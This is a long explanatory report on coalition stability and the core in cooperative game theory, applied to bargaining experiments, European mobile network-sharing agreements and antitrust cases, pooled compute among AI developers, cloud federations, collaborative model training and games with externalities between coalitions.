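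The computer chose one player at random to propose a coalition and how to divide the points. If anyone included in the proposal rejected it, another player made the next one. Participants played 20 rounds, with new partners each time. In a second version, every player, including one left out of a pair, received 100 extra points whatever happened. The extra points should make no difference in theory.

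More than 86% of the 720 games ended with a pair, and only one ended without an agreement. The endless cycle of offers that an empty core makes possible almost never happened. Most pairs split their points equally, so each member got 130, compared with 100 from an equal split among three. In the original version, trios were more common than pairs in the first round, but pairs were more common from the second round on, and the gap kept growing.

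Pairs made up 78% of outcomes when the excluded player got nothing and 95% when that player got 100 points. Funaki and colleagues suggest that participants felt less guilty about excluding someone who still got something.

The pairs also wasted points, since a trio could have split its 300 points 140, 140 and 20 and left all three players better off than they were when two of them formed a pair and split its points equally. Funaki and colleagues explain the result by adding the effort of bargaining to the theory, arguing that three people need more time and discussion to agree than two.

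When a core exists, people are much more likely to form the grand coalition. Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining Experiment*, had groups of three students bargain by computer. Anyone could make or accept an offer at any time, and every member of a coalition had to consent to an agreement. In one game, the coalition of all three players was worth 120, A and B together 90, A and C 70, and B and C 50. This game has a core, which includes the division 65, 30 and 25, for example, but not an equal split, because A and B would receive only 80 together when they could get 90 by themselves.

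The students' agreements were often in the core when there was one. Most of the others were in a larger set called the equal division core. A division is outside this set only if some coalition could make all its members better off by splitting its own value equally. For example, suppose A, B and C receive 45, 40 and 35. A and B together receive 85 and could get 90 by leaving, so the division is not in the core. But if they left and split the 90 equally, A would get 45, the same as before, and so has no reason to leave.

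In most of the remaining agreements, the students seem to have paid little attention to the weakest pair, B and C. Each received less than half of what the two were worth together, yet they did not leave. An agreement is in the core only if no coalition, including the least valuable one, could do better by leaving.

The core did worse in the experiment reported in *Humans and the core partition* (Collins and Etemadidavan, 2022). Participants played glove games, in which players hold left or right gloves and only matching pairs have value. They formed the coalitions that the core predicts in about 42% of 62 games.

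The bargaining procedure also matters. Nash, Nagel and colleagues (2012), in *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games*, had groups of three play a game repeatedly. In each round, players could hand their power to one of the others, who then chose how to divide the coalition's payoff. This procedure was quite successful at producing efficient cooperation. In a single round, a strong player often divided the money roughly according to the Shapley value or the nucleolus. Over all rounds, players' payoffs differed little, and equal division was the best prediction for about 80% of groups. Players who took too much tended to lose the next vote.

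Strength can even be a disadvantage. In *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021) found in a laboratory and on two online platforms that the players with the most resources were often left out. These players asked for larger shares, and weaker players, expecting this, turned to one another from the start. Nor do more resources always make a player a more valuable partner. *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* used a game with three transport companies of sizes 4, 3 and 2, in which a coalition needs a combined size of 5. Any two companies can reach 5, so the largest has no better alternatives than the smallest.

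These experiments support the core's predictions about which players will cooperate more than its predictions about how they will divide the gains. They are only indirect evidence about companies, because the participants played for small sums and knew exactly what every coalition was worth, while operators negotiate over large investments whose value they have to estimate.

### Real agreements

Operators in Europe also mostly share networks in pairs. In its *Report on Infrastructure Sharing as a lever for ECN/ECS Environmental Sustainability* (2025), BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, describes country by country the agreements to share active equipment, such as antennas and base stations. Almost all involve two operators or two corporate groups. Cano and colleagues predicted from their model that three operators would usually share one network, but they also noted that several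 real joint ventures had two equal owners.

Cullen International's *RAN sharing with spectrum pooling is the most diffused type of mobile network sharing* (2026) counted 29 active sharing and roaming agreements in a survey of 32 European countries. Despite the title, operators pooled spectrum in only nine of these agreements, and in 13 they shared radio equipment but kept their spectrum separate. This may help explain why larger coalitions are rare, since pooled spectrum produced most of the gain in Cano and colleagues' model.

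Many of these agreements have lasted a long time, as the examples from BEREC's list show.

| Country | Operators | Start | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Orange and T-Mobile | 2011 | Still on BEREC's list in 2025 |
| Greece | Vodafone and Wind Hellas (now Nova) | 2013 | Extended from 3G to 4G and 5G |
| Spain | Telefónica and Yoigo | 2013 | Regulator annulled parts of it in 2015 |
| Finland | DNA and Telia | 2014 | Operators announced an expansion in 2021 from about 50% to 62.5% of the country's land area |
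| Latvia | Tele2 and Bite | 2020 | Joint company closed in 2022 |
| Germany | Telefónica and 1&1 | 2021 | 1&1 moved to Vodafone in 2024 |

The German case is closest to the kind of departure the core describes. 1&1, a new operator, used Telefónica's network where it had no coverage of its own, then negotiated a deal with Vodafone and switched. Switching was fairly easy because 1&1 was buying a roaming service, whereas partners in a joint venture have to divide up or replace equipment before they can leave.

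The Latvian venture failed before it had fully started. Tele2 and Bite wanted to share all their spectrum, but in 2021 the regulator allowed them to share only part of it. The two operators suspended the project and closed the joint company the following year. BEREC gives no reason for their decision, but the restriction may have removed much of the gain, because a coalition is worth less when it can pool only part of its spectrum.

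In Sweden, two agreements to share 3G networks wound down as the technology aged. Telia shared one network with Tele2, and Telenor shared another with Hi3G (known as Three). Both pairs were ending their cooperation in 2025, when their licences were due to expire. Tele2 and Telenor also had a joint company for newer networks, Net4Mobility, which BEREC described as strong and ongoing. Tele2 was therefore in coalitions with both Telia and Telenor, although the standard models place each operator in only one coalition at a time.

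In 2020 Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone planned to share base stations in parts of Germany where only one of them offered 4G. The regulator and the competition authority objected that the plan could discriminate against competitors. The two operators then opened it to others, and in 2021 Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica signed three two-party agreements, one for each pair, each covering several hundred base stations. All three operators benefited without having to agree on a three-way split of the gains.

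### What competition authorities allow

European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless their benefits outweigh the harm. Legal cases show that authorities generally view network sharing favourably, according to CERRE, a European research centre on regulation. But authorities often attach conditions, and the Czech case illustrates their concerns.

Czechia has three main mobile operators. The two largest, T-Mobile and O2, agreed to share their 2G and 3G networks in 2013 and their 4G networks in 2014, according to the timeline in Hoernig's *Network Sharing*. T-Mobile ran the shared network in the west of the country, and O2, later replaced by its sister company CETIN, ran it in the east. The shared network excluded Prague and Brno, the two largest cities. About three quarters of the country's mobile subscribers used it.

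Vodafone, the third operator, complained to the European Commission in 2015. It argued that because it had fewer customers than its rivals, it would earn less from a new base station and so could not afford to invest as much. The Commission's *Case AT.40305* (2022) records that Vodafone's market share had nevertheless stayed fairly stable since 2010.

The Commission was mainly concerned that T-Mobile and O2 had less reason to improve their own networks. It provisionally found that the agreements had kept T-Mobile from using one of its frequency bands for 4G in the east. An operator that wanted to add equipment in its partner's half of the country also faced unfavourable financial terms. The exchange of information further weakened its incentive, because it would gain little from an improvement that its closest competitor knew about in advance.

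The Czech telecoms regulator had been less worried in 2015. It expected no harm to retail competition in the short term, partly because infrastructure was a small part of an operator's costs, but it wanted to monitor the long-term effects on innovation.

The case ended in 2022 without a finding that the companies had broken the law. They promised to modernize the network, charge each other cost-based prices for additional equipment, and exchange only the information needed to run it. According to the European Commission's press release *Antitrust* (2021), the promises on network sharing were to last until October 2033, and breaking them could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Boyce (2022) reported in *Deutsche Telekom, PPF settle EU's Czech network sharing probe with commitments* that the companies also promised not to extend the agreement to Prague and Brno in the coming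 years.

Denmark's competition authority imposed similar conditions on Telenor and Telia in 2012. Their internal charges had to reflect underlying costs, and they had to offer other companies the antenna sites they no longer needed. Rules on internal prices can affect a coalition's stability, because the division of the gains that would keep both partners in may require a payment between them that the authority does not allow.

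In Spain, Telefónica gave Yoigo wider coverage in exchange for the use of Yoigo's 4G network, which allowed Telefónica to delay building its own. The competition authority found that this restricted competition without producing benefits that justified it. In 2015 it fined Telefónica €6 million and Yoigo €300,000.

### Why most coalitions are pairs

Operators probably share networks in pairs because of both competition law and their own incentives. In a country with three operators, an agreement among all of them would leave no independent network, and the Commission had serious concerns about the Czech agreement even though Vodafone remained outside it. Operators can expect a larger coalition to face more objections, which lowers its value before they start negotiating.

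But authorities sometimes prefer larger coalitions. German authorities objected to a two-party plan because it excluded competitors. France's spectrum licences require its four operators to share equipment and frequencies in some areas with poor coverage.

The law also cannot explain why some countries have no sharing. BEREC lists seven with no active sharing agreement, including the Netherlands, where Magalhães and colleagues found so much idle capacity at night. Nothing in the list suggests that authorities there had blocked a two-party deal. More likely, the operators expected to save too little or did not want to give up the advantage of a better network. ECTA, an association of telecoms companies, told BEREC that most agreements in Europe came from commercial negotiation, not regulation.

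The three-operator example with an empty core shows that pairs can form without legal pressure, and the experiment by Funaki and colleagues shows that people do form them in such games. However, limited capacity is a weak explanation for many of the real agreements. Those in Austria, Finland and Portugal, and one of several in Italy, mainly cover thinly populated areas, where a single network could often serve every operator's customers. The models predict a grand coalition there, but the operators formed pairs. Competition law, rivalry and the difficulty of negotiating with a third company explain those pairs better than an empty core does. France's four operators did agree to share one network in such areas, but they did so to meet a licence obligation.

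## Would a shared pool of computing power have a stable division?

A pool of compute has a stable division if output always grows in proportion to the chips and electricity that go in. The members can find that division from prices, but they may not need a coalition, because renting compute from one another would work as well. If developers pool compute to reach the minimum size for a training run, however, there may be no stable division, or the only one may give everything to one member.

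For these results, we assume for now that a pool does not affect developers outside it, so one number, v(S), describes what each coalition S can achieve.

### Where the gains come from

Developers could gain from pooling if they need compute at different times. Suppose one developer needs 100 units by day and 40 at night, and another needs 40 by day and 100 at night. Separately they must own 200 units in total, but a shared pool of 140 would be enough for both. The gain shrinks if a developer can fill its quiet hours with training runs, because it then has less idle compute to lend.

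The gain from pooling is also small if the peaks barely differ. Yu, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Individual to Shared Ownership*, modelled three companies that run data centres and invest in a solar plant for 20 years, with a government subsidy. If each built its own plant, they would save $30.102 million in total compared with buying all their electricity from the grid. With a joint plant they would save $30.113 million. The extra $11,000 is less than 0.04%, and negotiating the contract would probably cost more than that. Solar capacity costs the same per kilowatt at any size in this model, so pooling helps only when one company can use electricity that another doesn't need at that moment. The three companies' daily patterns were too similar for pooling to help much. A stable division of the savings still exists, and gives the companies $10.954 million, $10.698 million and $8.461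 million.

Sharing fixed costs can produce a larger gain. If three developers each need a grid connection and one connection has room for all of them, they can save the cost of the other two. As with base stations, such a pool has a stable division, but no division is stable if each connection has room for only two developers.

Some training runs are also too expensive for one developer. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the largest runs had become unaffordable for academic and open-source groups, and all the leading AI companies had partnered with large cloud companies to get enough compute. Building a computing cluster typically costs about ten times as much as one training run on it. The paper proposes a US-led partnership in which allies would pool money to build such clusters.

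Finally, developers may own different inputs. One may have chips waiting for electricity, while another has a large grid connection and too few chips.

### Pooling chips and power

Owen (1975), in *On the core of linear production games*, analysed a general game in which players pool resources to make products that sell at fixed market prices. Production is linear, so doubling every input doubles the output, and every coalition uses the same recipes. In symbols, v(S) is the largest value of

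p·x, subject to Mx ≤ r(S) and x ≥ 0,

where x lists how much of each product the coalition makes, p lists the market prices, M gives the resources that one unit of each product needs, and r(S) lists the resources that the members of S own.

Suppose developers make one product, such as hours of model training. Each unit is worth 1 and requires one unit of chips and one unit of power. Developer A owns 4 units of chips and 1 of power, B owns 1 and 4, and C owns 2 and 2. A coalition pools its members' chips and power, and its output equals the smaller of the two totals.

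| Coalition | Chip units | Power units | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A and C | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B and C | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| A, B and C | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If every chip unit and every power unit has a price of one half, and each developer receives the total price of what it brings, then A and B each bring five units and receive 2.5, while C brings four and receives 2. The payments add up to 7.

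This division is in the core because no coalition can produce more than the total price of what it owns. The prices that Singh and colleagues put on customers and base stations work the same way. A and B together receive 5, exactly what they could produce as a pair. A and C together receive 4.5 but could produce only 3 as a pair, and the same is true of B and C.

Economists call these shadow prices. In the general game, they are the prices y that minimize the total price of the grand coalition's resources,

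y·r(N), subject to yM ≥ p and y ≥ 0.

The condition yM ≥ p means that the resources in each product must cost at least as much as the product sells for. Owen used a duality argument to prove that paying members at these prices always gives a division in the core. Singh and colleagues later applied the same argument to base stations.

The example has more than one set of shadow prices because the pool has equal amounts of chips and power. Any chip price from 0 to 1 works, as long as the two prices add up to 1. A then receives between 1 and 4, and B receives the rest of the 5 that the two produce together. C always receives 2, the same as it could produce alone, because its chips and power already match. The core consists of exactly these divisions. Setting both prices to one half gives the middle division, which is also the Shapley value and the nucleolus.

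A linear pool is also less fragile than coalitions in general, because if one developer leaves, those who remain can still find a stable division among themselves. Perea, Puerto and Fernández (2012) note in *Avoiding unfairness of Owen allocations in linear production processes* that every smaller group of players in such a game also has a core.

### Renting instead of joining

At prices of one half, the three developers could get the same result without a coalition. A keeps one chip unit to use with its own power and leases the other three to B for 1.5. A produces 1 and ends up with 2.5. B produces 4, pays 1.5 and also ends up with 2.5. C works alone and produces 2. Total output is still 7, but nobody has to calculate what each coalition could earn or negotiate an agreement among all three. Some AI developers already lease compute from rivals.

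But with only one seller and one buyer, A and B have to bargain over the rent, and any chip price from 0 to 1 is consistent with the core. Competition can narrow the range. If A had a second power unit, the three developers would own 7 chip units and 8 power units, leaving one power unit spare. The shadow price of power would fall to zero and that of chips would rise to 1, so A would receive 4, B 1 and C 2.

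B gets no more than it could produce alone, although output would fall from 7 to 4 without it. The core would allow B as much as 3. Martínez Mori and Toriello (2025) point out in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* that Owen had shown that some divisions in the core do not come from shadow prices.

But suppose there are three developers like A, three like B and three like C. Three As and two Bs together own 14 chip units and 14 power units, so they can produce 14 without the third B. Any one B can therefore be replaced by the others. The core shrinks to a single division, the one given by the shadow prices, in which each A receives 4, each B 1 and each C 2. Owen proved that the core generally shrinks to the market outcome once there are enough copies of the players, except in degenerate cases, where it only gets closer to that outcome. *On the Core and Dual Set of Linear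 Programming Games* gives exact conditions for the core to reach it. A rental market is therefore a better substitute for a coalition when there are many developers than when there are three.

Perea and colleagues consider shadow prices unfair because even a slight surplus of a resource makes its price zero. In one of their examples, the other players can earn nothing without player 2, but player 2 receives nothing. They also note that players may gain by disposing of their surplus. In the example above, if B gave up one power unit, the pool would again have 7 of each, and B would receive 2 instead of 1 at prices of one half. They propose payments that ignore the surplus, but prove that such payments cannot always stay in the core.

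Linear production also assumes that members can divide resources as finely as they like and pay one another. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026), which studies games with indivisible resources or choices, notes that calculating the value of even one coalition can be very hard. Whole data centres are closer to indivisible resources than hours of chip time are.

Payments between members matter most when the pool makes one thing for everybody. Martínez Mori and Toriello describe three bus riders who each pay a dollar. Two can use either a short line or a long one, but the third can use only the long line. If the bus company spends all the money on the long line, the first two riders may prefer to leave and run the short line for themselves. Developers that share a data centre could face the same problem if two of them want one kind of chip and the third wants another. The third could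 pay the others to accept its choice, but only if utility is transferable.

### When a training run has a minimum size

Now suppose a training run needs 100 units of compute and produces a model worth 1. Compute beyond 100 units adds no value. A has 60 units, and B and C have 40 each. A can complete the run with either B or C, but B and C together have only 80 units.

The value is therefore 1 for A and B, for A and C, and for all three, and zero for every other coalition. A and B must together receive at least 1, as must A and C, which leaves nothing for C or B respectively, so the only division in the core gives everything to A.

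The Shapley value would give A only two thirds, so it is outside the core, as in Singh and colleagues' example with one indispensable operator. No single price per unit of compute produces the core division either, because A receives 1 for its 60 units and B receives nothing for 40 identical units.

A small change in the size of the run can transform the result.

| Compute the run needs | Coalitions that can complete it | Divisions in the core |
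|---|---|---|
| 61–80 units | Any two, or all three | None |
| 81–100 units | A with B, C or both | A receives everything |
| 101–140 units | Only all three | Any division |

If the run needs 80 units or fewer, any two developers can complete it, including B and C without A, so a developer who is left out can always offer one of the partners a better deal. If it needs more than 100, all three are required and any of them can block the project. B has the same amount of compute in both cases, but its bargaining position depends on whether another developer can replace it.

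In practice, B would not lend its compute for nothing, because it could rent it out. Suppose 40 units earn 0.1 elsewhere and 60 units earn 0.15. In the 100-unit case, the only division in the core then pays A 0.9 and B and C 0.1 each. A small, replaceable partner of a developer with indispensable compute should therefore expect roughly the market rent for its machines and no share of the model's profit.

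B and C could improve their position by agreeing to negotiate as one. A would then face a single partner with 80 units, and any split that paid both sides at least their rents would be stable. The agreement would have to be binding, because A needs only one of them and could offer either B or C a little extra to abandon it.

*Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory* (2025) describes a similar game, in which coalitions without the infrastructure provider earn nothing. Giving that provider the whole payoff is again in the core, although the paper uses this division only to prove that a core exists. People may also be less ruthless than the theory predicts. In the repeated bargaining experiment by Nash, Nagel and colleagues, players who took too much tended to lose the next vote. A developer that expects to need partners for its next training run has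 a similar reason not to take too much.

### Cloud providers that pool machines

The closest tested models come from markets for computing and data, and none of them measures how AI developers behave. Some concern cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. Providers can form a federation to fill an order too large for any one of them.

In *Cloud Federations in the Sky*, Mashayekhy, Nejad and Grosu give an example with three identical providers, each with 8 processor cores. A customer wants three virtual machines that need 11 cores in total. The customer pays $1.32 and the machines cost about $1.08 to run, leaving a profit of $0.24. Any two providers can fill the order, but one alone cannot, and a third adds no profit. The game's core is therefore empty, as it was for three operators with half-full networks.

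Because of this, Mashayekhy and colleagues designed a procedure for forming smaller groups. Every provider starts alone. Two groups merge if they would earn more together than either does separately, and a group splits if part of it could earn at least as much without the rest. When no more changes are possible, the most profitable group serves the customer.

They tested it in a simulation with eight providers and 100 orders, each too large for a single provider. The providers' costs were set at half of Amazon's prices in eight regions. On average, the procedure examined 48 of the 255 possible groups. The groups it chose earned nearly as much as the best ones found by exhaustive search, while groups chosen at random earned less than half as much.

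The cheapest provider was in every group. For the smallest orders, it worked with the second cheapest, and the third cheapest joined them for only 40% of orders. More expensive providers joined as the orders grew. A similar pattern would leave developers with costly compute out of most pools, except when a project was too large for the developers with cheaper compute.

Mashayekhy and colleagues call the resulting groups stable, but their definition is weaker than the core. It requires only that no member can leave without harming another. They also assume that providers prefer the group with the highest total profit, regardless of their own share. In the example with three providers, the procedure selects a pair that earns $0.24. If the two split this equally, the excluded provider could offer one of them more than $0.12 to change partners. The simulation shows that providers can find profitable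 groups quickly, but not that those groups would stay together if members received competing offers.

The same researchers added trust and reputation in *A Trust-Aware Mechanism for Cloud Federation Formation*, which matter when a provider depends on its partners to finish a job. Guazzone, Anglano and Sereno (2014) took much the same approach to cloud providers as they did to phone companies. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Coalition Formation in Green Cloud Federations* models providers that run one another's workloads to reduce their energy bills.

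### Parties that train one model together

Other researchers have studied organizations, such as hospitals, that pool data to train one model. This differs from sharing machines because anyone with the model can easily copy it. *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning* (Chen, 2020) gives the example of two datasets that are worth 1 each and 2 together. In an ordinary game, the owners would split the 2 and gain nothing by pooling, but if each receives a copy of the joint model, each has something worth 2.

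*Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) changed the definition of stability for such cases. A trusted central organization collects the data and gives each party a model, which may be less accurate than the best one available. The arrangement is stable if every possible coalition has at least one member whose model is as good as the one the coalition could train by itself. That member has no reason to leave, so the coalition does not form.

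Giving everyone the best model is always stable under this definition, but parties with valuable data may think it unfair. Rewarding parties in proportion to their Shapley values can give some a reason to leave. In one example, party 1's data is worth 7, party 2's is worth 5, and the combined data is worth 8. The Shapley values are 5 and 3. If party 1 receives the full model, worth 8, party 2's proportional reward is 4.8, less than the 5 it could get alone.

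Sim and colleagues therefore let the parties soften the proportional rule. A party's reward is

(its Shapley value ÷ the largest Shapley value)^ρ × the value of the full model,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. At 1, rewards are proportional, and at 0 everyone gets the full model. In the example, party 2 is willing to stay once ρ is about 0.92 or lower.

They tried this with three parties that each had 250 artificial data points. Party 1's data covered the whole range of one variable, while parties 2 and 3 each covered a different half. The three parties' Shapley values were 34.57, 29.24 and 30.78. Proportional rewards gave every party a better model than it could train alone, but parties 2 and 3 could do better as a pair because their data was complementary. The coalition became stable only when the central organization lowered ρ and gave parties 2 and 3 better models. In tests with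 medical and housing data, most parties' predictions improved, but around 15% of the time they got worse.

Whether proportional rewards are stable also depends on how the parties measure value. Chen simulated seven data holders and found that proportional rewards were stable when three similar data points counted as worth three times as much as one. When Chen used a measure that gave less credit for additional data, four of the seven received too little. With the first measure, Chen also found a stable proportional reward for three simulated hospitals that each shared about 200 breast cancer data points. Developers that disagree about how quickly the benefits of extra compute diminish could similarly disagree about whether an offer is good enough.

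Later work faces the same problem. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) uses a different version of the Shapley value but needs the same correction to keep parties from leaving. In *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2026) instead choose payments that minimize the largest complaint of any subgroup, and apply them to organizations that jointly train a system to detect network intrusions.

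Parties with plenty of their own data may not want to join. *Model-sharing Games* (2020) treats joint training as a hedonic game in which all parties have the same amount of data. The only arrangement in the core is for everyone to train together when each has little data, and for everyone to train alone when each has a lot. But if parties can blend the joint model with their own, training together is again the only arrangement in the core. By analogy, large developers might be more willing to pool resources for a general model that each could adapt than for one finished product.

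Copying the trained model also changes the result for the 100-unit training run. When the developers had to divide a value of 1, A received everything. If each could use a copy worth 1, A could give copies to B and C without losing any value, and all three would be satisfied. This works only if A's copy keeps its full value when B and C have the same model, which is unlikely if all three sell to the same customers.

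## What changes when outsiders gain or lose from a coalition?

Developers that sell to the same customers affect one another even when they don't cooperate. If A and B train a better model together, C may lose business. If A and B publish a safety test, C can use it without paying for it. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. When outsiders benefit, each developer is tempted to leave the coalition and let the others do the work. When outsiders lose, developers have more reason to stay, but two of them may also gain by shutting out the third.

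Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, gives climate treaties and mergers as examples of externalities between coalitions. What countries gain from signing a treaty depends on what the non-signatories do, and what two companies gain from merging depends on how their rivals react. Externalities can also arise in pools of chips and power. In Owen's model of linear production, each coalition uses only its own resources, but *On the effects of a common-pool resource on cooperation among firms* (2016) studies firms that draw on a shared resource, as data centres on the same electricity grid do, so one group's profit depends on the others.

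### One coalition, several values

For games with externalities, Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, replaced v(S) with the partition function V(S, P). It gives the value of coalition S when all the players are grouped as P. Three developers can group themselves in five ways: all separate, all together, or one of three pairs with the third developer outside. A is alone both when everyone is separate and when B and C form a pair, so the coalition containing only A needs a value for each case. If the two values are equal for each developer, v(S) is enough.

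The core also needs a new definition, because a group that is thinking of leaving can't calculate its payoff without predicting how the rest will respond. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, list several assumptions that theorists have made about this, and each produces a different core:

- **Alpha-core:** the group expects the others to do whatever hurts it most.
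- **Gamma-core:** the group expects the others to split up and act alone.
- **Delta-core:** the group expects the others to stay together as one coalition.

In each version, a division is in the core if no group expects to gain by leaving.

### Free riding, stability and exclusion

Suppose three developers earn 4 each when all are separate and 18 in total when all three form one coalition. An equal split gives each developer 6. The table shows three cases that differ only in what happens when two developers form a pair. The last three rows show the possible payments to each developer in each core.

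| | Free riding | Stability | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer when all are separate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A pair, in total | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| The developer outside the pair | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| All three together, in total | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Alpha-core | 4 to 8 each | 2 to 8 each | empty |
| Gamma-core | 4 to 8 each | 4 to 8 each | empty |
| Delta-core | empty | 2 to 8 each | empty |

In the free-riding case, a developer that leaves on its own earns 7 if the other two stay together. To keep all three, the coalition would have to give each at least 7, which takes 21, and it has only 18. If the other two would split up instead, the leaver would earn only 4, less than the 6 it would get from an equal split of the 18. No pair wants to leave, because two developers together earn 12 under the equal split and only 10 as a pair.

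In the stability case, forming a pair takes business from the outsider. The pair earns 2 more than its members did separately, and the outsider earns 2 less. A developer that leaves the three-way coalition gets 2 if the other two stay together and 4 if they separate. A pair that leaves gets 10 in total. In each case, those who leave earn less than they would from an equal split of the three-way coalition's earnings.

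In the exclusion case, a developer that leaves alone would still lose, but any two developers can earn 14 units without the third. Giving every pair at least 14 would take 21 units, and all three together earn only 18, so at least one pair can gain by leaving. Predictions about what the others would do make no difference here, because only one developer remains when a pair leaves. If a pair forms and splits its 14 units equally, each member gets 7 and the third developer gets 1, for a total 3 units below what all three could have earned together.

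The danger therefore comes from developers leaving one at a time when outsiders can free-ride, and from developers leaving together when outsiders lose by being excluded. A rule that penalizes a developer for leaving by itself would help against free riding, but it would not stop two developers from leaving together and remaining partners.

The table also illustrates a general relationship Chander describes. When outsiders gain from other players' coalitions, any division in the delta-core is also in the gamma-core, and when outsiders lose, any division in the gamma-core is also in the delta-core.

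### Will the others stay together?

In the free-riding case, whether A can safely leave depends on what B and C do next. They earn 5 each as a pair and 4 each separately, so it seems at first that they will stay together and A can leave.

Chander argues the opposite, on the grounds that players look further ahead. If B also leaves, all three are separate and earn 4 each, so all would gain by reuniting to earn 6 each. B gives up 1 unit for a while to earn 1 unit more later. If A foresees this, it has no reason to leave. Chander shows that an equal split is stable in this sense in a class of games that includes the free-riding case. Chander also supports the result with a repeated game in which players try again to form a coalition whenever they all end up separate. But the argument requires B to be patient, and A may hold out in the hope that B and C will pair up again.

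When one player leaves a coalition, the remaining players sometimes have an immediate reason to split up. *Cooperative oligopoly games* (2011) shows that the gamma-core is not empty in a market where firms sell the same product at a price that falls as their total output rises. With three identical firms, its formula gives profits in these proportions: 9 each when all compete, 16 for two firms acting as one, and 36 for all three acting as one. The firm outside a pair also earns 16, because the market then has two equal sellers. That is more than the 12 it would get from an equal split of the 36, so a firm would leave if the others stayed together. But the other two would together earn 18 by competing with each other and only 16 as a pair, so they would probably split up, leaving the departing firm with 9.

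*Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) finds a similar contrast in another game among firms. The gamma-core is never empty, but the delta-core is empty if there are enough firms or if three or more have similar enough production costs.

A developer may also be unsure what the others will do. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let each group assign probabilities to the possible responses and leave only if its average payoff would rise. In the free-riding case, if a developer believes that the other two will stay together with probability p, it expects

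7p + 4(1 − p)

from leaving. This is more than 6 only if p is above two thirds. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove that an equal split can remain stable as the number of identical players grows, provided that potential leavers become sufficiently doubtful that the others will form large groups. They justify this by the difficulty of coordinating many players. The condition concerns beliefs, however, and a developer that wrongly expects the others to stay together will still leave.

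The alpha-core avoids these questions by assuming that outsiders will respond in whatever way most hurts those who leave, but it can then count implausible arrangements as stable. Gutierrez and colleagues object that it lets players be deterred by responses the others would never rationally choose. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) gives an example with three companies, each with far more data than the next. A partnership between the two largest is in the alpha-core, although the largest would earn more if all three worked separately. The largest stays only because it fears that its partner would otherwise join the smallest company. The partner would not do this, because it would earn less that way than by working alone.

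### What could each operator earn alone?

Ignoring externalities can give the wrong answer even with two players. *Quantifying the Benefits of Infrastructure Sharing* (Andrews, Bradonjić and Saniee, 2017) models two phone operators that can either compete or combine their networks. Each pays a fixed cost to enter the market and a cost per unit of data it carries. When they share, they use the lower of the two fixed costs and the lower of the two unit costs, and they charge customers a single price that maximizes their joint profit.

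The table gives the profits in their main example, in millions of dollars. The last row applies a formula from their appendix to the same example.

| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only operator in the market | 376 | 350 |
| Competing with the other | 50 | 96 |
| Sharing, Shapley value without externalities | 213 | 187 |
| Sharing, Shapley value with externalities | 177 | 223 |

The operators earn 400 together by sharing. If they competed instead, they would earn 50 and 96, so both divisions in the table leave them much better off. This makes the example closest to the stability case, although with two players there is no third party to exclude. The operators could earn 376 and 350 alone, but each only if the other disappeared. If we used those figures as the alternative to sharing, no division of the 400 would be stable, because the operators would need 726 between them.

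The choice of baseline also changes which operator gets more. Operator 1 would be the slightly more profitable monopolist, but operator 2 does better when they compete. Andrews and colleagues consider the monopoly figures more suitable for rural areas, where a late entrant would probably not build its own network. The competitive figures suit cities, where both operators feel they have to be present.

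Much of the gain comes at customers' expense. The price rises from $3.75 million per petabyte of data when the operators compete to $10 million when they share. If a regulator held the price at the competitive level, the operators would still earn 286 together, split into 120 and 166, because sharing reduces their costs.

An operator might also try to take the whole market by offering so much capacity that its rival cannot make a profit. Operator 1 would earn 254 if operator 2 gave up, and operator 2 would earn 271 if operator 1 gave up. Each would earn more than it gets from sharing. If both tried it, both would lose money. An operator that expects its rival to give up may therefore refuse an agreement that would benefit both.

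### Competitors that share data

Tsoy and Konstantinov asked when competing companies would pool data to train machine learning models. In their main model, a better model reduces a company's cost per unit sold. With n data points, the expected cost is

a + b ÷ n^β,

where a is the cost with a perfect model, b is the amount that better models can save, and β is higher when the task is easier to learn. The companies' data is equally useful, and training and legal costs are zero. Each company then chooses how much to sell. The products' similarity, which I will write as s, ranges from 0 for unrelated products to almost 1 for nearly identical ones.

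With two companies, the one with less data is always willing to share everything, but the one with more data will agree only if its rival's share of the combined data is above a threshold. When β is 1, the formula gives a threshold of one third if s is one half, and about 41% if the products are nearly identical. When β is one half, which means the task is harder, the threshold falls to about 31% with s still at one half. The threshold is higher when companies compete by setting prices, because that competition is fiercer.

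Partial sharing makes agreement easier. Suppose the larger company has twice as much data as its rival, their products are nearly identical and β is 1. The larger company would reject a deal in which both share everything, because its rival has only a third of their combined data. But if they can negotiate how much each shares, the smaller company shares all its data and the larger one shares about 13% of its own.

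In the same model, two companies may exclude a third. If all three have the same amount of data and β is 1, everyone's costs fall most when all three share, but two companies that share only with each other gain an advantage over the third. The profit formulas imply that a pair earns more by shutting out the third whenever s is above one half. Side payments would not help, because the companies are identical and any unequal split leaves some pair with less than an equal split does. If s is below one half, the companies compete less directly and sharing among all three is stable.

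Tsoy and Konstantinov also simulated markets with several companies whose datasets differed in size. The company with the most data proposed a coalition first, and the coalition formed only if every company it invited agreed. Across 10,000 simulated markets per setting, coalitions were smaller on average when products were more similar or the task was easier.

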